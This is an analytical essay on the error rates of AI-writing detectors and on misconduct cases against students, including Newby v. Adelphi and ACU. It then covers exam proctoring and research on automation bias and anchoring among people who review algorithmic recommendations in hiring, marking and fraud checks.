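The detector is as good in the last row as in the first, but most of the students it accuses in the last row are innocent because few students cheated. Turnitin, whose software many universities use, reported that 10% of recent Australian submissions were more than 80% AI-written (Jha, 2026, *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI*). That figure is close to those in the first two rows, but it comes from Turnitin's own system and may include AI use that lecturers allowed.

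The risk of a false flag also grows over a degree. With a 1% false-positive rate, an honest student who submits 30 essays has about a 26% chance of being flagged at least once, if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a student writes in much the same style each time, so the false flags would fall repeatedly on fewer students.

### What independent tests found

The best commercial detectors now seem to wrongly flag less than 1% of ordinary human prose as AI-written. Epoch AI tested the versions available in June 2026 on 495 passages by established writers, all written before ChatGPT existed. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none. Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4%, and 16 of those were fiction. But a detector with a true false-positive rate of 0.6% would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 495 passages, and the rate for student writing may differ.

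*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) used real application essays to an American master's programme. Of the people who applied before ChatGPT could have helped them, GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.8% and Pangram 0.3%. These rates are per applicant, and each applicant submitted several essays. GPTZero gave the researchers free access to its software.

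Open-source detectors are far worse. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) reports that they misclassified up to 78% of human text. Chicago Booth's account of the same research adds that even the commercial tools lost accuracy on passages under 50 words.

A detector with a low false-positive rate can still miss many cheats. In Epoch AI's test, the three detectors caught nearly everything that chatbots wrote from a simple prompt, but missed 10% to 18% of passages in which the chatbot imitated a particular author. Detectors can also miss text from new models. For *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 models rewrite scientific abstracts. Pangram flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts, but it missed most of the rewrites by Muse Glimmer, a model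 Meta released in August 2026.

The researchers also ran 23 of their own detectors, each set to flag 1% of human-written abstracts. About 12% of those abstracts were flagged by at least one detector. A lecturer who tries one detector after another until one supports her suspicion raises the false-positive rate in the same way.

### Edited essays and second-language writers

Many students write an essay themselves and then ask a chatbot to improve the English. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested how AI detectors respond to this kind of editing, using published abstracts from 2013–15. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the originals, but after a language model polished the prose, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. For recent abstracts, the figures were 80% and 49%. The model was told to improve the writing and make at least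 some changes, so its edits probably went beyond correcting grammar.

The researchers then ran the AI-written and AI-polished versions through a "humaniser", a program that rewrites text to evade detectors. The detectors flagged 4% or less of the rewritten texts. So a student who has a chatbot polish her own argument may be more likely to be flagged than one who disguises an essay the chatbot wrote. Whether polishing counts as cheating depends on the course rules, and a detector's score doesn't show whether a chatbot wrote the essay or only polished it.

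The concern about writers whose first language is not English goes back to a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) recounts that detectors wrongly flagged as AI-generated more than half of a set of essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. A limited vocabulary makes text more predictable, which lowers its perplexity.

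Later evidence is mixed. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers had written before ChatGPT was released. The false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. When human editors improved the English, one detector's rate rose from 25% to 32% and another's fell from 17% to 8%. None of the 13 was a leading commercial product, and one of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

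Isley and colleagues found no evidence that the commercial detectors wrongly flagged international applicants more often. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (Hao, 2026) cites larger studies, including Hao's own, in which carefully built detectors were not biased against non-native speakers. Hao works for the test maker ETS. Bias therefore doesn't seem inevitable, but a university needs results for the product it uses. None of the tests described here included Turnitin's detector, which was used in the best-documented accusations.

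### When a panel treats the score as proof

Suppose a misconduct panel hears the 89 cases from the first example one at a time. Each file contains a score close to 100%, and the panel finds the student guilty unless she can show that she wrote the essay, although the burden of proof should be on the university. The panel clears six of the nine innocent students because they have drafts. It punishes the other three, who typed their essays in one sitting and kept no notes. A student who retyped a chatbot's essay and saved it every ten minutes may also be cleared, because the saved versions look like drafts.

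To put the burden of proof back on the university, the panel would have to ask what evidence exists apart from the score. A second detector adds little if it responds to the same features of the student's style. The lecturer's opinion also adds less if she formed it after seeing the score, because automation bias may have influenced her.

*University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025), a report for the broadcaster ABC, describes the case of Madeleine, a final-year nursing student at Australian Catholic University (ACU). During a hospital placement, she got an email accusing her of using AI and had to write an explanation. ACU took six months to clear her. In the meantime her transcript showed "results withheld", which she believes was part of why she didn't get a graduate job.

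Turnitin's report marked 84% of an essay by a paramedic student at Australian Catholic University (ACU) as AI-written. He gave the university dozens of pages of evidence in his defence. When he asked for more evidence against him, ACU sent him the same essay without the highlighting. It eventually cleared him. In emails the ABC obtained, staff asked students for handwritten notes and internet search histories, a practice ACU says it has ended.

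ACU says it immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's detector was the only evidence. The ABC's documents indicate that staff regularly relied on Turnitin's report alone. Both could be true if staff opened cases on the score and dismissed them months later, but Madeleine would still have spent those months under accusation.

Internal documents at Australian Catholic University (ACU) recorded nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. ACU calls those figures "substantially overstated", and they are hard to reconcile with the other figures it has given. If 90% of the referrals concerned AI, only about 600 did not. ACU says about half of its confirmed breaches involved AI, so it can't have confirmed many more than 1,200. It dismissed about a quarter of referrals, or 1,500, which leaves about 3,300 unexplained. Whatever the correct total is, it includes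 all referrals, not just those of students who were wrongly accused.

### Newby v. Adelphi

In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, submitted a history essay. Newby is autistic and had help from a tutor in the university's support programme. Turnitin gave the essay a score of 100%. Newby's professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero, met with him and reported him for misconduct.

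Oelze considered more than the score. Newsday, a local newspaper, reports that he thought the essay too advanced for a first-year student, off the course's focus and reliant on works he had not assigned. A tutor's help could explain some of that. Oelze also wrote in his report that Newby said he had used Grammarly, a writing assistant, but denied that AI had written the essay. Newby's parents ran the essay through two other detectors, which gave it a 0% chance of being AI-written.

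The university's integrity officer found Newby responsible and sent him to a plagiarism workshop. Oelze then wrote to Newby that he had expected the officer's team to reach its own decision. Instead, he said, "their system defaults you as responsible unless you contest the claim again". Newby appealed, and the same officer rejected the appeal, saying a group of faculty had found the evidence sufficient.

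On 28 January 2026 a state trial judge annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. Marber (2026) held in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* that Oelze's email undermined the accusation on which the rest of the case depended. Adelphi had also denied Newby an adviser of his choice, ignored the results from the other two detectors, and let one person decide both the case and the appeal. The judge did not rule on whether Turnitin's detector is accurate or whether Newby had used AI. The parents' results are not strong evidence of innocence, since detectors miss a lot of AI text, but the university still had to consider them.

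### Whether to keep the detector

The case for detectors is better if a flag only starts a conversation. In the first example, a flag raises the chance that a chatbot wrote the essay from 10% to about 90%. At 15 minutes each, talking to all 1,000 students would take 250 hours, while talking to the 89 flagged students would take about 22. The lecturer can ask a student to explain her argument, look at her drafts and compare the essay with something she wrote in class. If the nine innocent students can show that afternoon that they wrote their essays, they lose very little. Hao compares banning detectors to banning cars because of accidents, and recommends similar safeguards.

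Switching the software off also wouldn't stop lecturers from suspecting people. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge whether essays were AI-written. Given one essay of each kind, they would have found the AI one more suspicious about 70% of the time. The researchers used GPTZero's labels as the right answers, so this figure measures agreement with a detector. The officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after the researchers allowed for quality. Nobody records how often a lecturer's hunches are wrong, so a student can't ask for their error rate as they could with a detector.

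ACU abandoned Turnitin's detector in March 2025 after finding it ineffective. *The problem that no one can outsource to an algorithm*, a blog post by the consultancy CAQA, adds that the university was concerned about missed cases and that students could see little of how the tool reached its results. Danny Liu of the University of Sydney told the ABC that academics are "not police" and that universities should check whether students are learning.

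It is also hard to get staff to treat a score as only a prompt. Turnitin itself warns universities not to punish anyone on the score alone, and the University of Melbourne requires staff to consider other evidence before they report a student. But its student union's advocacy service told Farrago, a student publication, that many allegations in 2023 rested solely on the score. The service says training and new policies have since improved matters. A university that can't give lecturers time for those 89 conversations is probably better off without the detector.

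### Monitoring exams at home

Universities can rely less on detectors by setting supervised exams, but software may do much of the supervising if students sit these exams at home. Remote exam monitoring typically records the webcam, microphone and screen, and may stop the student from opening other programs. It can flag the recording when no face or a second face is in view, when the student keeps looking away from the screen, when someone speaks, or when the log shows a switch to another window or a block of pasted text. Some services have an invigilator watch live, while others have a lecturer or one of the company's reviewers look at the flagged clips afterwards.

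These flags are easier to check than a detector's score because the reviewer can watch what caused them. If the clip shows a friend reading out answers, the case is clear. But a student may look away because she is thinking, and a voice in the recording may belong to a flatmate in the kitchen. A clip of her looking to the left doesn't show what was there. If the reviewer treats the flag as proof of cheating, the student has to prove that she wasn't looking at answers.

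Typing records have similar limits. Hao explains that people composing an essay pause, type in bursts and revise, while people copying one out do much less of this. A typing record can therefore expose a student copying from a chatbot on her phone, but a student who types up an answer she drafted on paper may leave much the same record.

Reviewing the clips also takes time. If 300 students trigger ten flags each, the lecturer has 3,000 clips, which at 30 seconds each would take 25 hours to watch. She may open only the recordings with the most flags, so the number of flags determines which students she reviews. If the first 200 clips show only people scratching their heads, she will probably watch the next one less closely.

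## Why people who check a reliable tool stop paying attention

A lecturer who has watched 200 wrongly flagged clips pays less attention to the next one. A tool that is nearly always right can have the same effect, because a reviewer who looks for its mistakes hardly ever finds one. People often call this over-reliance. Alberdi (2009) warns that the word obscures several causes, and that the usual responses, training and new procedures, don't address all of them. A reviewer may be unable to keep watching, may have learned that checking brings no reward, may have too much else to do, or may no longer know what a mistake looks like.

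### Watching for something that rarely happens

Suppose a delivery platform employs Marta to review accounts that its fraud software flags for closure. She gets 50 cases a day. If 2% are false positives, meaning honest drivers, she has about one to find each day. The platform then improves the software until only 0.2% are false positives. Marta now has to read about 500 files, or two weeks' work, to find one honest driver.

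*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in control rooms and on flight decks. Drawing on vigilance studies going back to 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Engineers therefore add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators won't watch it closely if it has worked for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't guarantee attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Marta could likewise click "approve" 50 times a day and leave a perfect record without paying attention to what she approved.

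The half-hour limit applies to some reviewers better than others. An invigilator watching a live feed of students has much the same job as Bainbridge's operators. But Marta opens a new file every few minutes and has to make a decision about each one, which probably keeps her more alert than watching a dial would.

Bainbridge's other objection applies to both of them. An organisation installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If the computer takes more factors into account than a person can, and works faster, the operator can't retrace its decision and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. To a reviewer like Marta, who sees a fraud score built from dozens of rules, almost any score may look acceptable.

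### What students missed in a flight simulator

Bainbridge argued from earlier research and ran no experiment. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether people with a computer aid miss things they would otherwise have noticed (*Does automation bias decision-making?*, 1999). Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details.

Eighty undergraduates flew a simple flight simulator for eight trials of just over eight minutes. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges and pressed a button whenever the plane passed a marked point on a map. Half also had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers told these students that the aid could fail in both ways but the gauges and the map were always right.

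An error of omission means missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. An error of commission means acting on a wrong output. The aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%, even though the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

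These students guessed, on average, that the aid caught about 81% of events, when it really caught 94%. They underestimated it and still failed to check it, so if a reviewer says she knows the tool makes mistakes, this is weak evidence that she looks for them. Students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility tended to make more errors of both kinds.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented the result as a warning about modern cockpits. But the aid also improved overall performance. Of all 100 events, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 on average, and students without it to 83.68. The aided group gained about 11 correct responses on the events that the aid handled properly and lost about six on the events where it failed. An employer that looks only at the total would see a real improvement, but would miss that its reviewers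 now contribute much less in the cases where the software is wrong, which are the cases it employs them for.

The students did all this for course credit in one session of little more than an hour. The experiment shows that people can come to rely on an aid almost at once, but not whether they would rely on it more or less after a year.

### How each success rewards not checking

Psychologists call one explanation learned carelessness. Suppose Marta checks software that is right 98% of the time, and a full check takes her six minutes while a glance takes one. A glance always saves her five minutes, and nothing bad follows when the software is right. Each time this happens, she becomes a little more likely to glance at the next case instead of checking it fully.

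Marta also overestimates the software's accuracy. With a 2% error rate and 250 cases a week, she closes the accounts of five honest drivers a week if she never checks properly. If only one of the five complains and reaches someone who tells her, she will think the software is wrong once in 250 cases, when it is really wrong once in 50. The less she checks, the fewer mistakes she discovers, and the more reasonable it seems not to check. Recruiters get even less feedback about the applicants a filter wrongly rejects.

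The best evidence for this comes from laboratory work on a simulated life-support system. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) summarises two earlier studies from the same line of research. A computer diagnosed each fault, and participants could verify the diagnosis by opening the relevant readings. When the diagnosis was wrong, 21% of participants in one study and 75% in the other accepted it, generally without having checked it properly. Participants who had never seen the aid fail, for example during training, checked less thoroughly.

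Only a minority of those who opened all the necessary readings accepted a wrong diagnosis. Most of the errors therefore came from not looking at the evidence rather than from weighing it badly. But a reviewer who never looks at the other evidence gives it no weight, so complacency can have much the same effect as automation bias. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey treat the two as closely related because both can start with attention moving elsewhere.

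Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment on how these habits develop and found that a failure of the aid affected people more strongly than a run of correct diagnoses did. This suggests that one mistake can undo a good deal of complacency, provided people can see it. Participants in the simulator could see when they had ordered the wrong repair because the warning light stayed red. Marta gets no such signal when she closes an honest driver's account.

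### Other work, and looking without seeing

Reviewers usually have other things to do, and a reliable tool gives them a reason to turn to those instead. In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues had 56 engineering students supervise the life-support system while doing two other tasks, one of which was to record the carbon dioxide level every minute. Some students diagnosed and repaired faults by hand. Others had an aid that diagnosed the fault, one that also listed the repair steps, or one that carried out the steps once the student approved them.

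Students with an aid did better than the manual group at both the main task and the additional ones, and found the work less demanding. They had spare attention and used it well. All three versions of the aid had a drawback when they were wrong, including the one that left the repair to the student.

The same thing can happen at Marta's platform without anyone intending it. Her manager sees that she gets through her cases quickly and asks her to answer drivers' calls as well. If she does a full check, she now has to leave the phone unanswered for five minutes. The extra work, which she has partly because the software is reliable, makes it harder for her to find out when the software is wrong.

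Workload can't explain everything, though. In the flight simulator, the aided students missed 41% of the unannounced events, yet they did not do measurably better than the others at their main task of following the moving target, and they found the session just as difficult.

More automation doesn't always reduce checking. In a 2002 study that Manzey and colleagues describe, one group used an aid that would act by itself unless they vetoed it. They spent more time checking its diagnoses than a group that had to carry out the steps themselves. The veto had a fixed time limit, so the groups also worked under different time pressure, which confounds the comparison. Still, people may take more care if they know the system will act when they do nothing.

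The life-support simulator hid each reading until a participant clicked on it, then showed it for ten seconds, so the researchers could tell who had opened the evidence. Some participants followed the aid's wrong diagnosis because they had not opened all the evidence. Others opened readings that contradicted the diagnosis but sided with the aid anyway. A third possible explanation is that people opened the contradictory reading without taking it in, which Manzey and colleagues compare to "looking but not seeing".

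This is a problem for any organisation that uses activity logs as evidence that its reviewers are careful. A log can show whether Marta opened a driver's trip history, but not whether she thought about it, dismissed it, or had her mind on the phone.

Professionals make these errors too. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2001 study of pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft. A decision aid helped the pilots respond correctly more often when its information was right, but when the information was wrong, they did worse than pilots with no aid, even though they could feel aircraft movements that contradicted it.

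### Losing the ability to recognise a mistake

Attention can recover overnight or after a bad scare, but skill takes longer to return. Bainbridge pointed out that someone who has only monitored a process for years may no longer be good at running it. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. An expert who stops practising can end up performing like the beginner. She may also be unable to tell whether the plant is behaving oddly or she misjudged her own last action.

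According to Bainbridge, knowledge also becomes harder to retrieve when people seldom use it, and they acquire this sort of knowledge by using it and seeing the results. They need a sense of the current situation too. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. Someone called in suddenly by an automated system has no time to do this.

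For essay marking, the danger would be greatest with the second generation of reviewers. A teacher who marked thousands of essays before her school bought scoring software can often recognise an odd score. Someone hired by an exam board to check the software's scores may never have marked an essay from scratch. Bainbridge reported the same worry about the automated plants of her day, where the monitors were former manual operators and the system was "riding on their skills". The cases a tool can't handle also tend to be difficult, so the reviewer needs more skill than usual when she has had the least practice.

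The argument is persuasive, but the evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker than the evidence for lapses of attention. Bainbridge compared experienced operators with inexperienced ones and reasoned about what happens in between, but did not follow the same people as they lost practice. Manzey and colleagues found that students had trouble returning to manual control after using the most automated aid, but none of them had used the system before the study. The result is therefore limited evidence of what happens to a skill someone has held for 20 years.

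An employer could measure the loss by having recruiters assess a set of files before they get the tool, and a similar set a year later without using it. It would also need to test a group of recruiters who never got the tool, since performance can change for other reasons.

### When checking is worth the effort

The reviewer's inattention may be a sensible choice about how to spend her time. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, sets out a simple model in which a better tool can lead to worse decisions even though the recruiter reasons correctly.

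A candidate is either good or not. The tool gives a score s between 0 and 1, and its precision is a number a, which is at least 1. The density of the scores, meaning how likely each one is, depends on the candidate:

good candidate: f(s) = a × s^(a−1)

other candidate: f(s) = a × (1 − s)^(a−1)

If a is 1, every score is equally likely for both kinds of candidate, so the tool is useless. As a rises, good candidates' scores bunch up near 1 and the others' near 0. Suppose that half of all candidates are good. After seeing the score, the recruiter can work out the posterior, which is the probability that this candidate is good:

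P = s^(a−1) / (s^(a−1) + (1 − s)^(a−1))

She earns 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. She can study the file and learn the truth, but this reduces her payoff by C, which is between 0 and ½, and leaves her with 1 − C. If she doesn't study it, she chooses the more likely answer. Studying the file is therefore worthwhile only if P lies between C and 1 − C. Outside that range, the tool has already made her sure enough to decide without the file.

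Take C = 0.2. At a = 2, P equals s, so she studies every file with a score between 0.2 and 0.8, which is 60% of the files, and gets them all right. She follows the tool on the other 40% and gets nine in ten of those right. Her overall accuracy is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96.

| Precision a | Tool's accuracy alone | Files the recruiter studies | Accuracy of the final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
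| 2 | 75% | 60% | 96.0% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 26% | 96.3% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 6% | 98.8% |

Accuracy falls from 100% to a low of about 95.6%, when the tool alone is right about 80% of the time, and then rises again. The recruiter is better off at every step because she saves more effort than she loses in accuracy. Her average payoff, minus the effort of studying files, rises from 0.80 in the first row to 0.98 in the last. The employer and the candidates bear the extra errors.

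In the model, whether a weaker tool is better depends on how much effort it takes to study a file. Suppose one tool is right 75% of the time and another 85%, the two levels that Dell'Acqua later tested. At C = 0.2, the recruiter is right about 96% of the time with either. If studying a file takes less effort (C = 0.1), she does slightly better with the weaker tool, at 99.0% against 98.4%. If it takes more (C = 0.3), she does better with the stronger one, at 92.9% against 91.0%.

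These results depend on the assumption that a recruiter who studies a file always finds the right answer. That is why a recruiter with a useless tool makes no mistakes, and why Dell'Acqua finds that distrusting the tool can never do harm, since distrust only makes her study more files. Dell'Acqua says he chose the assumption for simplicity, and that the tension would remain if effort helped without making the recruiter perfect. But suppose she is right only 72% of the time after studying a file. If the tool has already made her 80% sure of the answer, replacing that answer with her own judgement would make her wrong more often.

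### What recruiters did with better and worse tools

Dell'Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters through an online platform to assess 44 job applications each. He built the applications from an OECD survey of adult skills that had tested people's mathematics. The recruiters' only task was to pick out candidates above a certain level of mathematical ability, so he could check every decision against a known score. He paid them their usual hourly rates, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

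Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work without a tool or with one that was right about 75%, 85% or almost 100% of the time, and told those with a tool how accurate it was. The recruiters assessed the first four applications unaided and practised with their assigned tool on the next eight. After each of these 12 decisions, they learned whether they had been right. He analysed their decisions on the last 32 applications, which came to 5,184 after he excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

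Each group's figure in the table is the average for recruiters who had no tool plus the group's estimated difference from them, adjusted for recruiters' characteristics. The last column scores each decision on whether it was right and how confident the recruiter was, so a confident right answer scores 10 and a confident wrong one scores 1.

| Tool | Seconds per file | Clicks per file | Agreed with tool | Correct decisions | Confidence-weighted score |
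|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 8.1 | – | 72.3% | 7.08 |
| 75% accurate | 30.2 | 8.7 | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 |
| 85% accurate | 18.8 | 8.2 | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 |
| Almost 100% accurate | 18.8 | 8.1 | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 |

The clearest result is that recruiters with the 85% tool spent about 11 seconds less on each file than recruiters with the 75% tool, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. But they spent about as long as recruiters with no tool, so it would be fairer to say that the weaker tool made people take longer than that the better one made them less attentive. The no-tool result doesn't fit the model, in which recruiters without useful advice should make the most effort.

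The groups didn't differ reliably in clicks, which measured how many sections of an application a recruiter opened. People with the 85% tool seem to have opened roughly the same information and spent less time on it. The extra time in the 75% group also shrank, from about 12 seconds a file in the first half of the 32 applications to about eight in the second. Their accuracy didn't drop, so they may have become quicker. An hour is too short to tell whether the difference would have disappeared.

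Recruiters with the almost perfect tool had read that it was right more than 99% of the time. They still rejected its advice on 15% of files, and nearly all of those rejections were mistakes.

The recruiters' 53% agreement with the weaker tool is puzzling given the error rates. The tool was wrong on about 25% of files and the recruiters on 24.6%. When the two disagree about a yes-or-no decision, exactly one of them is right, so disagreement on 47% of files means that both were wrong on the same file only about 1% of the time. If their errors were independent, this would have happened about 6% of the time. Either the recruiters were extremely good at spotting the weaker tool's mistakes, although they were right only 72% of the time without help, or one of the measures doesn't capture quite what it appears to.

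Dell'Acqua's main claim is that recruiters made better decisions with the weaker tool. The difference in correct decisions is one percentage point, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about half the time if the tools had the same effect. On the confidence-weighted score, the difference is about 0.2 points out of 10, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance 5% or 6% of the time, depending on which characteristics the analysis adjusts for. Most of the weaker tool's benefit seemed to come from experienced recruiters, but splitting the sample makes the estimates even less certain.

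### Whether the recruiters should have slept more

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same figures. Professional recruiters using a tool that was right 85% of the time were themselves right only 74% of the time, so their overrides lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points. With the weaker tool, they were about as accurate as the tool alone. Collins concludes that recruiters gave too much weight to their own opinions, and that employers should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one.

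He is right about the arithmetic, and it is a serious problem for anyone who cites the experiment as a reason to keep people alert. Alertness helps only if the reviewer has information that the tool lacks. These recruiters had to guess strangers' mathematics scores from a handful of facts. The 85% tool was the most accurate of the algorithms that about 400 software engineers had built in an earlier study to predict mathematical ability from the same survey. A manager who has watched an applicant work for three summers knows more about that applicant than these recruiters did, and employers rarely have a known score that could show the tool is better.

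Collins also doubts that accuracy explains the change in the recruiters' behaviour. The instructions described the 85% tool as performing "very well", with "a few" mistakes, and the 75% tool as performing "well", with "some". Collins suspects that the recruiters responded to some of this wording and not to the percentages. If so, an employer might keep people attentive by describing a good tool more modestly.

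The practice round would have done little to correct a misleading description. Over eight files, a tool that is 75% accurate makes two mistakes on average and one that is 85% accurate makes 1.2, so many recruiters would have noticed little difference. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could give some recruiters the better tool with the weaker tool's description, and others the reverse.

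Collins expects that the difference in accuracy would not appear in a repeat of the experiment, but thinks the differences in time and effort are more likely to. That seems a reasonable reading of the tables. The experiment is fairly good evidence that people spend less time on each file with a tool they believe is better than with one they believe is worse, but poor evidence that they make worse decisions as a result. Nor does it support the claim in Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which Collins quotes, that a good tool leaves people worse off than having none. Recruiters with the 85% tool were right slightly more often than those without a tool.

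The stronger version of the claim still circulates. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a later article from Dell'Acqua's own institute, the HBS AI Institute, still cites the 2022 working paper and calls its results "clear and striking". That description fits the 11-second result but not the one-percentage-point result.

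## How a recommendation changes a reviewer's judgement

A recommendation may still influence a reviewer who reads the whole file. In the life-support simulator, some participants opened readings that contradicted the computer's diagnosis and accepted the diagnosis anyway. Likewise, a recruiter or teacher who studies the evidence carefully may decide differently because she has seen a score.

### Anchoring on a score

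People's estimates tend to drift towards a number they have just seen, an effect called anchoring. In the classic demonstration, published in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

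The wheel contained no information about the United Nations, so people had no good reason to move towards its number. A score from essay-marking software, however, usually contains some information about the essay's quality. Suppose a teacher would give an essay 14 out of 20 and the software gives it 8. If both are about equally accurate and make unrelated mistakes, the best guess is a mark near 11. If the essay is a satire and she knows the software marks satires badly, she should stay at 14. Anchoring makes her drift to 12 in both cases without a reason.

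The mark she ends up giving can be written as:

F = O + w × (E − O)

O is the mark she would give on her own, E is the software's mark, and w is the share of the gap between them that she closes. If w is one third, her final mark, F, is 12.

If she does this with every essay, the software will look better than it is. Suppose her independent marks would agree with the software's at a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.70, the minimum Texas accepts for essays. Closing a third of every gap would raise kappa to about 0.86, assuming she and the software would give the same average mark and spread their marks equally widely. The exam board would take this as strong confirmation from a human marker, although part of the agreement came from showing her the score. Texas avoids this by hiding its software's score from its human scorers.

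A researcher could measure the effect on teachers by giving two groups the same essays, with the software's score raised by two points for one group and lowered by two for the other. If the groups' average marks differed by 1.3 points, the teachers' marks would have moved by about a third of the four-point difference in the software's scores. Experiments on hiring can't supply this figure, because their participants choose between strangers. A teacher marking her own class knows what each pupil can usually do, which may make her harder to sway.

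### Choosing between equal candidates

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how people choose when the CVs give them no reason to prefer one candidate. They analysed the choices of 528 people in the United States, recruited through the online panel Prolific. For each vacancy, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white, two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unqualified.

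ChatGPT wrote the work histories. The researchers asked other people to rate them, and for each job used the four with the most similar ratings. All the candidates were men, and the researchers added names and memberships, such as a post in an Asian student association, to indicate each candidate's race.

Each participant filled the first vacancy without AI and then three more with recommendations that the researchers had fixed in advance. One set of recommendations was balanced, one was moderately biased and one was severely biased. The severely biased set recommended every candidate of one race and none of the other. The moderately biased set either favoured white candidates at the rates found in three real language models or reversed those rates to favour the other race.

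The researchers discarded any trial in which the participant chose the unqualified candidate, along with some early trials in which the AI had mistakenly recommended candidates in the wrong proportions. In each of the remaining 1,526 trials, the participant picked three of the four qualified men, which meant favouring one group by two to one. The table shows how often participants favoured white candidates for high-status jobs, such as construction manager or nurse practitioner.

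| AI recommendations | AI favoured white candidates | Participants favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Under moderate bias, the participants' rates did not differ significantly from the AI's. Some participants may still have departed from its recommendations, in opposite directions that cancelled out. Under severe bias, participants went against the AI in about one choice in ten. For low-status jobs, such as housekeeper or usher, participants favoured white candidates 85% of the time when the AI recommended only white candidates and 14% when it recommended none.

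The effect on each candidate is smaller than the 90% suggests, because "favouring" white candidates meant choosing two of them and one other man. Recommendations severely biased towards white candidates raised a qualified white man's chance of an interview from about 75% to 95%, and cut a qualified non-white man's from about 75% to 55%. The resulting gap of about 40 percentage points between men with equally good CVs is still very large.

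Participants in effect had to break a tie between suitable candidates, and the recommendation gave them an easy way to do it. None of their choices was wrong on merit. A recruiter who tossed a coin would also choose someone suitable each time, but over hundreds of vacancies would choose about equally from both groups. The biased recommendations consistently favoured the same group. This discrimination appears only in the totals, so an employer that checked the decisions one by one would find nothing to object to.

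The experiment doesn't show that people would pass over a better candidate because of the AI, since following its recommendation never meant choosing a less qualified one. The participants were also members of an online panel, not professional recruiters. Asked how much experience they had of hiring or managing staff, 39.2% said "a small amount", the most common answer, although experience didn't help to predict who followed the AI. Participants picked the unqualified candidate in 345 of the original 2,300 trials (15%), even though the AI never recommended him. That suggests a fair amount of carelessness, and professionals who have to work with the people they choose may take more care.

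Participants' opinions of the AI were a poor guide to its effect on them. Those who called the recommendations poor quality were still 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when the AI was severely biased against them. Among people who said the recommendations were unimportant, severe bias changed choices by an average of 4% when it matched a common stereotype and by 49.3% when it ran the other way. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people resist a bias more easily when it is obvious. These comparisons come from an exploratory analysis and need repeating, but an employer shouldn't rely on a recruiter's assurance that she ignored the score.

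Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates. This timed sorting task, often used in bias training, measures how readily people link two ideas, in this case race and status. These participants' choices seemed about 13% less stereotyped, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

A reviewer's file usually contains other evidence for or against a recommendation. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc asked people in the Netherlands to assess a teacher using a prediction of the teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert.

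The researchers took this as evidence against automation bias. It is evidence against people deferring more to machines than to other people, but they could still have given too much weight to advice from both.

In a second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, again whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The researchers call this selective adherence, which means following advice when it fits a stereotype and discounting it when it doesn't.

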